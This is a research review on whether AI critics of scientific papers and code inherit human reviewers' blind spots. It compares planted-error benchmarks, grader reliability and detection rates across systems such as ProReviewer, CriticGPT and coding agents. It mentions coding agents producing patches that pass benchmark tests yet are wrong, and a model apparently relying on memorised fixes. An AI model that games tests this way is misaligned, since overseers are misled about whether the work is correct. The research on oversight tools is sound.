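A test for human blind spots needs flaws that human reviewers miss. In the surgery part of CELS, Recchia and colleagues labelled a sentence flawed if both experts objected to it, ambiguous if only one did, and correct if neither did. This gave 598 flawed sentences and 479 ambiguous ones, and they left the ambiguous ones out of the evaluation. The rule is sensible for producing reliable labels, but it removes many flaws that one expert missed and treats any flaw that both missed as correct text. The datasets with inserted errors suit the test better, because the researchers knew where the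 errors were without relying on reviewers to find them.

Some of the datasets also over-represent errors that were hard for GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues chose buggy programs that GPT-4 had not recognised as flawed, and 80% of the questions in Adversarial MedQA are ones it had answered incorrectly. This selection can make a similar model look worse than people for reasons unrelated to its critique training.

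A test for blind spots should measure whether the critic names the error, since a critic that rejects a flawed answer for the wrong reason hasn't caught the flaw. FindTheFlaws separates recognising that an answer is flawed from naming the error. On Adversarial MedQA, the best model had an F1 of 0.94 for telling correct answers from flawed ones, but named the right error in only 80% of the flawed answers. A single clinician scored 0.55 and 34%.

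The score comes from a single clinician, so a developer would still have to collect reviews from a panel. The datasets also contain no scientific papers, so they can't be used to test whether a critic detects that a paper's results contradict its conclusion.

### Errors by the automatic grader

A test with hundreds of errors and several critics produces too many critiques for most developers to grade by hand, so they usually have a language model decide whether each critique names the planted error. The grader has to check for the error itself, because a comment on the same passage may be about something else. Kim and colleagues found that one AI reviewer commented on the same part of the paper for 64.2% of a human reviewer's points, but made the same criticism for only 27.1%.

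Graders often seem to be too strict. Teo and colleagues' grader was right 99.9% of the time on papers without planted errors, but recognised only 86.8% of the contradictions that their system had caught. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared a grader with a person on 100 reviews. They disagreed on five, and each time the grader had rejected a detection that the person considered correct.

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. Kim and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from estimates of how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect:

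true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Their grader accepted 87.1% of real matches (its sensitivity) and rejected 96.8% of non-matches (its specificity). Correcting for its errors raises a measured recall of 60% to 68% but leaves a recall of 20% unchanged. Without the correction, the gap between the two would appear to be 40 points instead of 48.

A grader's errors tend to make a blind spot look smaller if it is equally accurate on every flaw type, but if its accuracy varies, they can make a critic appear to have a blind spot it doesn't have. For example, critics can describe a reasoning error in many ways, so a grader may miss correct descriptions of reasoning errors more often than correct descriptions of missing baselines.

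A faulty answer key can also make a critic appear to have a blind spot. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models at first seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source, until an audit of the simulations used to label the designs found errors in the labels. Before reporting a blind spot, the developer should have a person check the answer key and a sample of the grader's decisions for every critic and flaw type.

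## Test results for AI reviewers of scientific papers

Fang and colleagues' tests of ProReviewer come closest to the comparison that a study of inherited blind spots needs. They trained four AI reviewers (critic models that write whole reviews) on papers and reviews from ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. All four started from Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). CycleReviewer and DeepReview, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, caught 2% and 5% of the planted reasoning errors. ReviewRL and ProReviewer, which also went through reinforcement learning, caught 17% and 27%.

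These differences are too large to be chance. Whether they come from blind spots in human reviews is much less clear.

### Four reviewers built on one model

The test used 115 papers accepted at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Each paper appeared in three altered copies with one error each, so each reviewer faced 345 errors. Some copies distort the paper's main finding, for example by dropping a condition on which it depends. Others change a result so that it no longer supports the conclusion, for example by lowering a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807. In the rest, the conclusion includes something that the experiments never measured.

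| AI reviewer | Training | Findings | Results | Conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer (8B) | Fine-tuning | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| DeepReview (8B) | Fine-tuning | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| ReviewRL (8B) | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| ProReviewer (8B) | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| Three prompted systems (397B) | No review training | 9–10% | 16–26% | 20–27% | 15–21% |

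In reinforcement learning, the largest part of the reward was another language model's rating of the review's technical depth (whether it engages with the methods and explains why a problem matters) and grounding (whether it points to a specific part of the paper). The rest rewarded valid, complete reviews and an overall score close to the human average. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model that gives 8 to a paper with a human average of 5 earns 1 − 3/9, or 0.67, for closeness. No part of the reward depended on finding an error. A model rewarded for specific criticism may learn to read the tables more carefully, but Fang and colleagues didn't test why error detection rose.

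ReviewRL and ProReviewer had the same reward and training stages, so the 10-point gap between them probably comes from how they read. ProReviewer opens one section at a time, takes about 20 steps per paper and is instructed to verify every claim it logs. ReviewRL's lead of 12 to 15 points over the fine-tuned reviewers is therefore the fairer estimate of what reinforcement learning added.

Even that estimate lacks a baseline, because the detection results don't include an untrained Qwen3-8B. Imitation did no harm if the untrained model would have caught 2% of the errors, but it removed most of the model's ability to catch them if the untrained model would have caught 15%. The results also don't include a version of ProReviewer that stopped after fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues did score such a version on review quality, but only 29% of its reviews were in a usable format, compared with 99%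 after reinforcement learning, so a detection rate for it would mostly have measured formatting. Among usable reviews, the quality score was 0.32 with no training, 0.43 after fine-tuning and 0.58 after reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning helped on that measure.

Nobody measured how often human reviewers catch these errors. ReviewRL's lead over CycleReviewer was 11 points on findings, 15 on results and 18 on conclusions, but this pattern can't be evidence that CycleReviewer inherited human blind spots unless we know which of the three kinds of error people miss most. About a third of the reviewers of the fictitious medical manuscript noticed that its results didn't support its conclusions. If the machine-learning reviewers CycleReviewer learned from are similar, a perfect imitator would have scored far higher than its 4% on conclusions. In that case, the model either lacked the skill or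 favoured common criticisms and dropped those that only a minority of reviewers make.

The detection counts are slightly uncertain because a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, decided whether each review mentioned the error. In a human check, about 12% of the detections it accepted were wrong. For example, it sometimes counted a generic request to discuss generalisability as a detection of an unsupported claim. Such mistakes would inflate the counts for reviews with more or broader comments. The comparison does not include a detection rate for reviews of unaltered copies, which would reveal this effect.

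### What the fine-tuned reviewers learned from

AI reviewers labeled "supervised fine-tuning" differ in how closely they copy human reviews. CycleReviewer comes close to copying them. *CycleResearcher* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes training data from 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers, with the reviewers' summaries, strengths, weaknesses, questions and scores. DeepReview's training data is more mixed. *DeepReview* (2025) describes a dataset that starts from human reviews, authors' replies and final decisions on 13,378 ICLR papers, which its developers used to construct chains of reasoning for the model to learn. Fang and colleagues retrained both systems on their own ICLR data, so these descriptions apply to the training methods but not to the exact text the retrained versions learned from.

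ProReviewer also depends more on human reviews than its training method suggests. The larger model that wrote its worked examples received a human review of each paper and had to reconstruct an investigation that could have produced it. Each example had to cover every point in the human review and could add others. Fang and colleagues also chose long reviews by people who said they were confident. Fine-tuning therefore trained ProReviewer to raise the points that reviewers raised, but trained it less strongly to omit the flaws they had left out, because the larger model was free to mention those flaws.

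The four systems differ in the text they imitated, how they read, the instructions they followed and whether they had reinforcement learning. Their results are consistent with the idea that models imitating human reviewers also copy their omissions, but equally consistent with the idea that an 8B model with a little fine-tuning isn't good at checking papers until it is trained further.

### An average that barely moves

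Fang and colleagues took their planted errors from Dycke and Gurevych, who had instead measured whether an error changes the review at all, even if the review doesn't mention it. A reviewer with several things to say may reasonably leave one out, but flawed papers should get harsher reviews on average.

One test of AI reviewers used 391 flawed versions of 133 papers. It also used 540 harmless versions, with changes such as British spelling, passive sentences or extra spaces, because an AI reviewer may write a different review whenever the text changes. For each version, the test compared its review with the review of the original on three measures: the number of comments about the research logic, the share of statements that were positive, and the overall score. Human annotators checked a sample of the flawed versions and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness.

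Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 AI reviewers, and none reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits on any of the three measures. Ten were general models with a review prompt, or several such models working together. The other two were trained on human reviews: DeepReviewer, from the DeepReview project, and Reviewer2, whose dataset contains more than 99,000 reviews of 27,000 papers, according to *Reviewer2* (2024). When all 12 were ranked by how differently they reacted to flaws and harmless edits, Reviewer2 came first and DeepReviewer ninth. Reviewer2 uses the old Llama-2 model and DeepReviewer uses Phi-4, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, and it doesn't show that models trained on human reviews are worse.

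Despite this result, the reviewers may have noticed some of the flaws. To check their method, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that always reports the flaw and lowers its score, and it differed significantly on all three measures. A reviewer that reports the flaw a fifth of the time would move the averages only about a fifth as far, and noise could easily hide a shift that small. Even after a harmless edit, the old and new reviews shared only 27–57% of their combined points. Fang and colleagues' later test is easier to interpret because it counts mentions of the errors. In that test, the prompted 397B systems found 15–21% of errors of the same kinds.

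### Small models and short requests

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then tested how many of them 12 systems could catch. OpenReviewer-8B, which was fine-tuned on about 79,000 human reviews, caught 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field of its training reviews. The best systems caught 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning.

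The errors fell into four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) and three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a figure that differs in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might be a set of percentages that adds up to more than 100. OpenReviewer caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors. It and another small open model also had the highest shares of false complaints on clean copies of the papers, so caution doesn't explain its low detection rate.

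That other model is a 14B detector from PaperAudit-Bench, a project on finding errors in papers, and it caught only 2.3% and 2.8%. The highest-scoring systems use far more capable models. The comparison would need Llama-3.1-8B, OpenReviewer's starting model, before it was trained on the 79,000 reviews. ProReviewer's 27% suggests that an 8B model can do better than OpenReviewer did, although the two tests used different errors.

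The results for large models that received two different requests are more informative. One request was a single sentence asking for a report like one from a journal referee. The other was 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how.

| System | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
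| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nearly nine in ten errors when given the short request. The long instructions raised its detection rate in machine learning to 51% without further training, so it could evidently find many more errors. The instructions may have given it some useful methods, but they can't have supplied the facts about each paper.

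Claude Code is a coding agent that can run programs and download papers. When given a short request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, it read each PDF and wrote its reply. With the long instructions and the same tools, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts to check numbers and mathematics. When asked for a review, some models seem to write what reviews usually contain, which seldom includes the results of such checks. They may have learned this from the human reviews in their original training data, in which case a model can inherit some of human reviewers' habits without any fine-tuning on reviews. This is a guess, though, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 caught 60% with the same short request.

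In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found a similar effect with simpler instructions. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and left the contradicting evidence in place, so a careful reader could find each one. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Adding an instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the tables, and the text against the figures, raised this to 22.2%.

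The two models also missed different things. Pixtral found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen found at most 28%. With text alone, Pixtral caught 36% of the numbers that contradicted the results, and Qwen caught 1%. With the ordinary request, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Pixtral had an advantage because it had also proposed the errors and judged whether a review mentioned them. An author rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

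Alharbi's scores are harder to attribute to human reviewers. People gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10. When they read only the text, both models gave every group of papers, including the clearly rejected ones, an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Models that had learned the reviewers' standards would have given the rejected papers much lower scores.

### Models have their own habits of attention

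A critic can neglect whole topics even if it has never been fine-tuned on reviews. Shin and colleagues compared eight prompted models with human experts on 685 papers that ICLR had rejected. They took the experts' views from the strengths and weaknesses in each paper's meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary justifying the decision, and filled in details from the individual reviews.

The models and the experts both criticised experiments more than methods, and both often questioned technical validity. But when listing weaknesses, the models neglected novelty and the treatment of earlier research, which the experts regularly criticised. The models also made about the same number of points about every paper, averaging 7.9 against the experts' 5.4. The pattern was much the same for large models, small models and models that reason at length before answering.

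Human reviews often criticize papers for lacking novelty, so they are unlikely to be the reason AI reviewers neglect it. A model that imitated human reviews more closely would presumably complain about novelty more often, but its complaints might not be correct. Judging novelty takes knowledge of other papers, and Shin and colleagues compared only the topics of comments, not their accuracy. Their expert list is also selective, because a meta-review keeps the points that mattered to the decision, and lack of novelty is a common reason to reject a paper.

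Teo and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and found that the pattern varied among them. For the aspects that criticisms addressed, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human reviewers (lower means more similar) was 0.44 for the older GPT-4o mini and 0.49 for GPT-5.1, but only 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 emphasised validity, while human reviewers emphasised clarity and novelty. All the models received the same simple review prompt, so the differences must come from the models themselves.

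Teo and colleagues also tested complete review systems on 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 papers. Their own system, which makes three passes over a paper before writing, caught more than 70% of the contradictions of a main claim when it could write four reviews. The next best system caught about a quarter as many. When they gave a simpler system the same Claude model, its detection rate rose considerably but remained well behind.

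Results were much lower on real mistakes. Teo and colleagues tested their system on papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server, with notes explaining the problem. The system named the exact problem in 16% of cases and raised a similar concern in 26%. Many of these papers were in mathematics and physics, and some notes were vague, so the drop from 70% doesn't measure how unrealistic the planted errors were. Still, the drop is a good reason not to treat 70% as the share of real errors such a system would catch.

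### What models catch without learning from reviews

Some large models find many mistakes that human reviewers let through. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published machine-learning papers, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and text that contradicts a table. They used one prompt to find mistakes and another to filter out doubtful ones. The researchers checked 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. In a separate test, the system caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

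Those 60 papers had all passed peer review, but the 263 mistakes in them may not all reflect human blind spots. Some reviewers may have noticed a wrong symbol and decided it wasn't worth mentioning, and authors may have introduced other mistakes while revising. The researchers considered 86 of the mistakes substantive. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a language model can find only what reviewers have taught it to look for.

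AI reviewers can miss errors even when explicitly asked to find them. *FLAWS* tested five large models from 2025 by asking them to pick out passages that might contain a planted error serious enough to invalidate a claim. GPT 5 did best, including the right passage among its ten guesses for 39.1% of the errors. The other models did so for between 19.8% and 35.2%. Fine-tuning on the habits of human reviewers cannot explain these results, because the researchers used general-purpose models and told them what to look for.

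Litvak's test on psychology papers gives a better idea of how much different models' misses overlap. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 planted errors. All the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. Most misses were therefore specific to particular models, whereas a blind spot inherited from human writing in general should show up in all of them.

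However, running the same model three times didn't reveal any additional errors. Litvak didn't try different temperatures, which might have produced more varied reviews. But the result suggests that a developer gains much more from adding a different model than from pooling samples of the same one.

The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. One paper lost a statistical transformation that its meta-analysis required, and another lost the sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure. Litvak doesn't give a separate detection rate for deletions, so we can't tell how hard they were to detect, apart from the seven that no system caught.

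### Missing text is a problem for models too

Omissions matter here because human reviewers' clearest shared blind spot, allocation concealment, also involves missing information. Models have trouble with missing text even in tasks unrelated to reviewing, so if a critic trained on human reviews failed to notice a missing description, the reviews might not be the cause.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether a model can identify what is missing from a document by comparing it with the original. According to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, models found inserted text with F1 scores of 86–99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find omissions. The task became harder when fewer parts were missing. Models that reason before answering often wrote reasoning three times as long as the document and still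 did poorly.

*AbsenceBench* proposes that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. Attention compares the current position with the tokens that are present, and a deleted sentence leaves no token to direct the model to the gap. Models did substantially better when the researchers marked each deletion with a visible placeholder. This supports the explanation, because the placeholder gives the model a token to attend to without hinting at what the missing text said.

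Paper reviewing is harder than this in one way, because the critic has no original to compare with and has to know what a complete paper would contain. That knowledge can be enough to spot an omission, as when AI reviewers complain about missing baselines, which they do constantly. Human reviews contain so many requests for baselines that a model can learn to ask for them almost regardless of the paper, so imitation probably helps with this kind of omission. It should help least with omissions that human reviewers rarely mention, because the model already has difficulty noticing what is missing and the reviews give it few examples to learn from.

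A fine-tuned critic's failure to notice an omission may therefore have nothing to do with its reviewers.

In the study of medical notes, changing the question revealed some omissions. The researchers removed an important examination finding from a note but left it in the transcript of the consultation. A model that judged the note as a whole passed it, but a procedure that checked the note for one fact at a time detected the omission. A physician who didn't know which version was which agreed that the finding was missing.

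## Test results for AI reviewers of code

The standard training set for code critics is public, so we can see what a model fine-tuned on it could have learned. Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) built it for a model called CodeReviewer and describe how in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*. Most published tests, however, use general language models that are given a prompt and have not been fine-tuned in this way, and the two kinds of critic should be considered separately.

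### Comments collected from GitHub

Li and colleagues took popular open-source projects from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and kept those with at least 1,500 pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project, and other developers can comment on particular lines. The researchers paired each comment with the block of changed lines it referred to, plus a few unchanged lines around it. A model trained on these pairs receives the block as input and has to produce the comment, such as "This method should be private".

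The researchers dropped comments that programmers made on their own changes. When several comments concerned the same block, they kept only the earliest. If the first reviewer asked for a clearer name and the second pointed out a crash, the training set contains only the comment about the name. The model then learns to pass over a bug that a person caught.

Two to three times as many changes drew no comment as drew one. The comment-writing examples leave these changes out, so a model trained on those examples never sees a case where the right response is to write nothing. Li and colleagues did include the uncommented changes in a second task, where the model predicts whether a change needs a comment, and labelled them as correct. That label is wrong whenever the reviewer missed a bug. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) cites a finding that the number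 of comments on a file is related to its place in the alphabetical list that reviewers work through, probably because their attention fades. A bug in a file near the end of the list is therefore more likely to be labelled as correct code.

The labels also reflect only what happened during the review. If a project accepts a change and a user reports a crash a month later, the change keeps its original label or comment about naming.

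The CodeReviewer model gets only one block of changed lines, while a human reviewer can also read the rest of the pull request, the surrounding project and the discussion so far. Heumüller and Ortmeier surveyed 24 studies of automated code review and found none that gave a model the earlier discussion.

### Pairs that don't fit the task

Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, estimated how many of the 117,739 training pairs are usable. They drew 383 at random, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Two researchers independently judged whether each comment was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the changed lines alone, then settled their disagreements. They rejected 184 pairs, or 48%.

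In 98 of the rejected pairs, the comment didn't ask for a change. Most of these were questions or passing remarks. Another 61 comments depended on information the model wasn't given, such as code elsewhere in the file, and 25 were too vague or tentative to act on. The questions and remarks are normal in code review but are poor examples for a critic. The 61 that depend on missing context may do more harm. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that a model trained on them learns to guess, which would produce false alarms as well as misses.

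Earlier studies put the share of noisy pairs at 38% and 25%, and one of them used a language model to remove the noise. Centellas-Claros and colleagues report that this only partly improved the comments that models generated, and they then tried such filters themselves. One of the better versions, which used GPT-3.5, kept 167 of the 383 pairs. It raised the share of suitable pairs from 52% to 71%, but discarded 40% of the suitable pairs. A current model might do better.

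Even a perfect filter couldn't add comments that reviewers never wrote. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes a more elaborate cleaning procedure that evaluates comments using criteria such as clarity, conciseness and civility. A clear, short and polite comment about a variable name meets these criteria even if the same lines contain a bug that nobody mentioned.

Giving more weight to experienced reviewers' comments seems more promising. Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, trained models on the same data but weighted each comment in the training loss by how much its author had written or reviewed in that project. Suppose that 40% of experienced reviewers' comments and 10% of other reviewers' comments concern functional defects, and that each group wrote half of the comments. A model that copies everyone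 equally would devote 25% of its comments to functional defects. Tripling the weight of the experienced reviewers' comments would raise that to 32.5%.

The best model weighted toward experienced reviewers identified 129% more functional issues than CodeReviewer, but only 21% more evolvability issues. The larger gain was in functional issues, which experienced reviewers are more likely to raise. Among studies of code critics, this is the best evidence that models pick up the habits of the reviewers they imitate, although the comparison doesn't measure recall.

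### How often tools raise the concerns that people raised

Prompted tools have had more thorough tests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned human review comments into automated tests that fail on the code as submitted and pass once someone fixes the problem. An AI tool reviews the pull request, a separate coding agent revises the code using the tool's comments, and the researchers then run the tests.

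They started with 1,313 comments and ended with 234. Most of the comments they dropped were conversational or too subjective to test. They also removed any problem that the coding agent couldn't fix even with the original human comment, so a failed test should reflect the tool's review and not the agent's skill.

The four tools use general language models with instructions and access to the project. As far as is publicly known, none uses a model fine-tuned on the GitHub pairs.

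| Tool | Comments written | Tests that run the code (42) | Tests that inspect the code's text (192) | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together the tools passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. This understates how many of the problems they noticed, because a test can require one particular fix. In one project, a human reviewer objected that a 200-character limit was too short and asked for a field without a limit. Claude Code pointed out the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it, so it failed the test, which required an unlimited field.

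Zhang and colleagues also sorted the comments into ten categories. Compared with people, the tools wrote more about robustness (such as unusual inputs) and testing, and much less about design, documentation and maintainability. Tools and people devoted similar shares of their comments to security, efficiency, compatibility and error handling. The tools' recall was highest for the robustness and functional problems that people had raised, and low for design and documentation. On maintainability, they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests.

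About three quarters of what people report in code reviews doesn't concern function, so a critic that had absorbed human reviewers' habits should show nearly the reverse of these results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that maintainability and design depend on a project's own conventions, which the tools don't know. In one case, a reviewer asked for a different method of checking where the program was running, only because the rest of the project used it. Functional problems are more often visible in the changed lines themselves.

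These results cover only problems that people had already caught.

### Comments that match no human comment

In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) examined what a prompted model adds. They collected 447 useful comments that people had made on 179 pull requests, then prompted GPT-4 Turbo to review the same files. The model made the same recommendation as the human reviewer in 45 cases (10%). The total was 103 (23%) including cases where it noticed the same type of problem in the same place but was vague or proposed another fix.

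The model wrote 1,290 comments, of which 1,189 matched no human comment. An unmatched comment may be a false alarm, or it may describe a flaw that the human reviewer missed or didn't bother to mention. To find out which, Crupi and colleagues read a random sample of 292 unmatched comments alongside the code.

| Judgement of the unmatched comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 |
| Not meaningful | 68 |
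| Generic, such as asking the author to double-check | 86 |
| Not evaluated, because it required knowledge of the project | 23 |

One meaningful comment caught a clear bug that the human reviewer had missed. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of website domains if they grew too long, but it stored the shortened second list under the name of the first. In another case, the model flagged two log messages as duplicates, although they were in alternative branches and could never both appear.

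If the sample is representative, about 470 of the 1,189 unmatched comments were meaningful, slightly more than the 447 comments from people. This doesn't make the model an equal reviewer, because the researchers had not worked on the projects themselves and counted a comment as meaningful if developers should at least consider it, which is a lower bar than a confirmed bug. The share was higher for newer tools in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where two annotators judged 77 of 92 comments (84%) useful, though these came from only six pull requests.

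GPT-4 Turbo performed worse with more context. When Crupi and colleagues added the pull request's description, all the changed files and the files they import, exact matches fell from 10% to 4%. The model also found nothing wrong in 56% of the pull requests, up from 4%. So the limited context in CodeReviewer's training data isn't the only obstacle, at least for a model of that generation.

More specific questions didn't help either. The researchers chose three types of change that people had requested and the model had always missed: renaming a method, improving an error message and correcting the condition of an "if" statement. For each type, they wrote a prompt that told the model what to check, and it answered "ok" every time. Narrow questions had worked well for the beginners who checked trial reports and for several AI reviewers of papers. Here the model may have lacked the skill, particularly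 to spot faulty conditions, though whether a method needs a better name is partly a matter of taste.

Both studies conclude that AI reviewers can complement people. The benefit depends on people continuing to look for problems themselves. Crupi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 29 professional developers who started from an AI-generated review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. Adding the number of problems the model and the person each catch alone would therefore overstate how many they catch together.

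### Patches that pass their tests but are wrong

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three prompted general models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, review 90 patches (proposed fixes) for Django, a framework for building websites. Coding agents had written the patches, and all had passed the tests of a popular benchmark. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The models could run code and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

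The models accepted 65–78% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45–51% at high effort. They rejected 6–20% of the correct patches, depending on the model and setting.

Many of the reviews that accepted a wrong patch nevertheless described what was wrong with it. The nine combinations of model and effort produced 495 reviews of wrong patches:

| Verdict on the wrong patch | Reviews | Reviews that named the defect |
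|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 205 | 146 |
| Accepted | 290 | 111 |
| Total | 495 | 257 |

The models rejected 41% of the wrong patches, but their reviews named the defect in 52%. A person who reads the comments could still stop a patch that the model had accepted, but an automatic gate that uses only the verdict would let it through. In these cases the model reports the defect but doesn't treat it as serious enough to reject the patch, whereas ProReviewer tends to log a problem and leave it out of the review.

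That decision may often be right, because the prompt told the models to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the strict test checks. It clearly requires that behaviour for only six. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 but only one of the six. However, a language model judged what the bug reports required, language models also decided which reviews named the defect, and no person checked either set of judgements.

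Opus may have missed some wrong patches because it remembered the official fixes. Given only the bug report, it could often reproduce lines of the fix, presumably because it had seen them in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 31% when it could recall only part. This difference has two possible explanations that don't involve human reviewers' habits. Opus may compare a patch with the fix it remembers instead of checking the code, as Shen and colleagues suggest, or bugs with well-remembered fixes may be harder to review.

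Shen and colleagues used Mäntylä and Lassenius's categories to sort the findings in reviews that rejected a patch. Of 293 findings, 260 concerned function and only nine concerned evolvability, largely because the prompt included an instruction not to reject a patch over style. The result still shows how easily instructions can move a prompted critic away from the usual balance of human code reviews.

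### Instruction files for coding agents

Human reviewers' advantage was largest in Yang and colleagues' study of instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to behave in a project, for example which commands to run. The files are written in ordinary language, so no program can test whether a rule is true or necessary. The three prompted agents had access to the whole project, but each recovered only 1.3–3.9% of the human reviewers' concerns, and together they recovered 6.9%.

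The table compares what people and AI reviewers wrote about in real pull requests with what the best of the three agents recovered in the test.

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments | Human concerns recovered by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed rule or detail is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% | 27 of 648 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% | 10 of 199 |
| The content is trivial | 5.6% | 0.4% | 1 of 146 |
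| A command or link doesn't work | 5.1% | 8.2% | 9 of 134 |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5 of 98 |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% | 2 of 76 |
| The file refers to something that never existed | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0 of 38 |

AI reviewers wrote about formatting far more often than people did, but the best agent found only two of the 76 formatting problems that people had raised.

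The missed concerns were often substantive. Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent caught. In one case, a person pointed out that a file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, while an agent praised the file for its correct folder structure.

The very low recovery rates probably exaggerate the agents' limits. In the wider collection of pull requests, 69% of those that changed an instruction file also changed other files, so the agents may have concentrated on the code. About a third of the reviews by Codex, the weakest of the three, were under 600 characters. The list of human concerns must leave out many flaws, because 72% of 2,870 pull requests received no substantive review of the instruction file from anyone.

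### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested a critic fine-tuned on human comments and a prompted general model on the same known defects and reported recall for each type of defect. The studies of prompted tools therefore can't show whether training on human comments would have made those tools better or worse at finding functional bugs. Crupi and colleagues leave models trained specifically for code review to future work. *Prompting and Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Automated Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) tests both fine-tuned Llama models and prompted GPT models, but on the CodeReviewer data, not on known defects.

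The nearest substitute is *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* by Begolli, Aksoy and Neider (2025). They fine-tuned models on review comments about C# code, some from GitHub and some from a software company, and compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. Six engineers rated how informative and relevant the models' comments were on 20 code changes.

Fine-tuning brought the comments of CodeLlama-7B, a model already trained on code, closer to the wording of human comments and improved both ratings. It also brought the comments of a DeepSeek model trained to reason before answering closer to human wording, but both ratings fell slightly. Begolli and colleagues think that fine-tuning on short comments without explanations weakened the DeepSeek model's reasoning. That would fit the idea that imitation suppresses a skill the model already had. But the test covered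 only 20 changes, and the ratings don't show which defects either version missed.

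## Training critics on human ratings and planted bugs

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to imitate critiques people had written of short summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train a code critic, CriticGPT, on people's ratings of critiques, mostly critiques of programs in which people had planted bugs. The two critics reviewed different material, so we can't compare their scores directly, but each study gives evidence about which errors a critic can catch when people miss them.

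### Giving a critic to the people who taught it

OpenAI paid contract labelers by the hour to read a story or article, write questions such as "Summarize the story's setting" and answer them in up to a paragraph. The labelers also criticised model-written answers, one flaw at a time, and rated each flaw's severity. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on about 15,000 of these critiques. They also trained the same model to write summaries, judge whether a summary had any flaw and predict whether a labeler would find a critique helpful.

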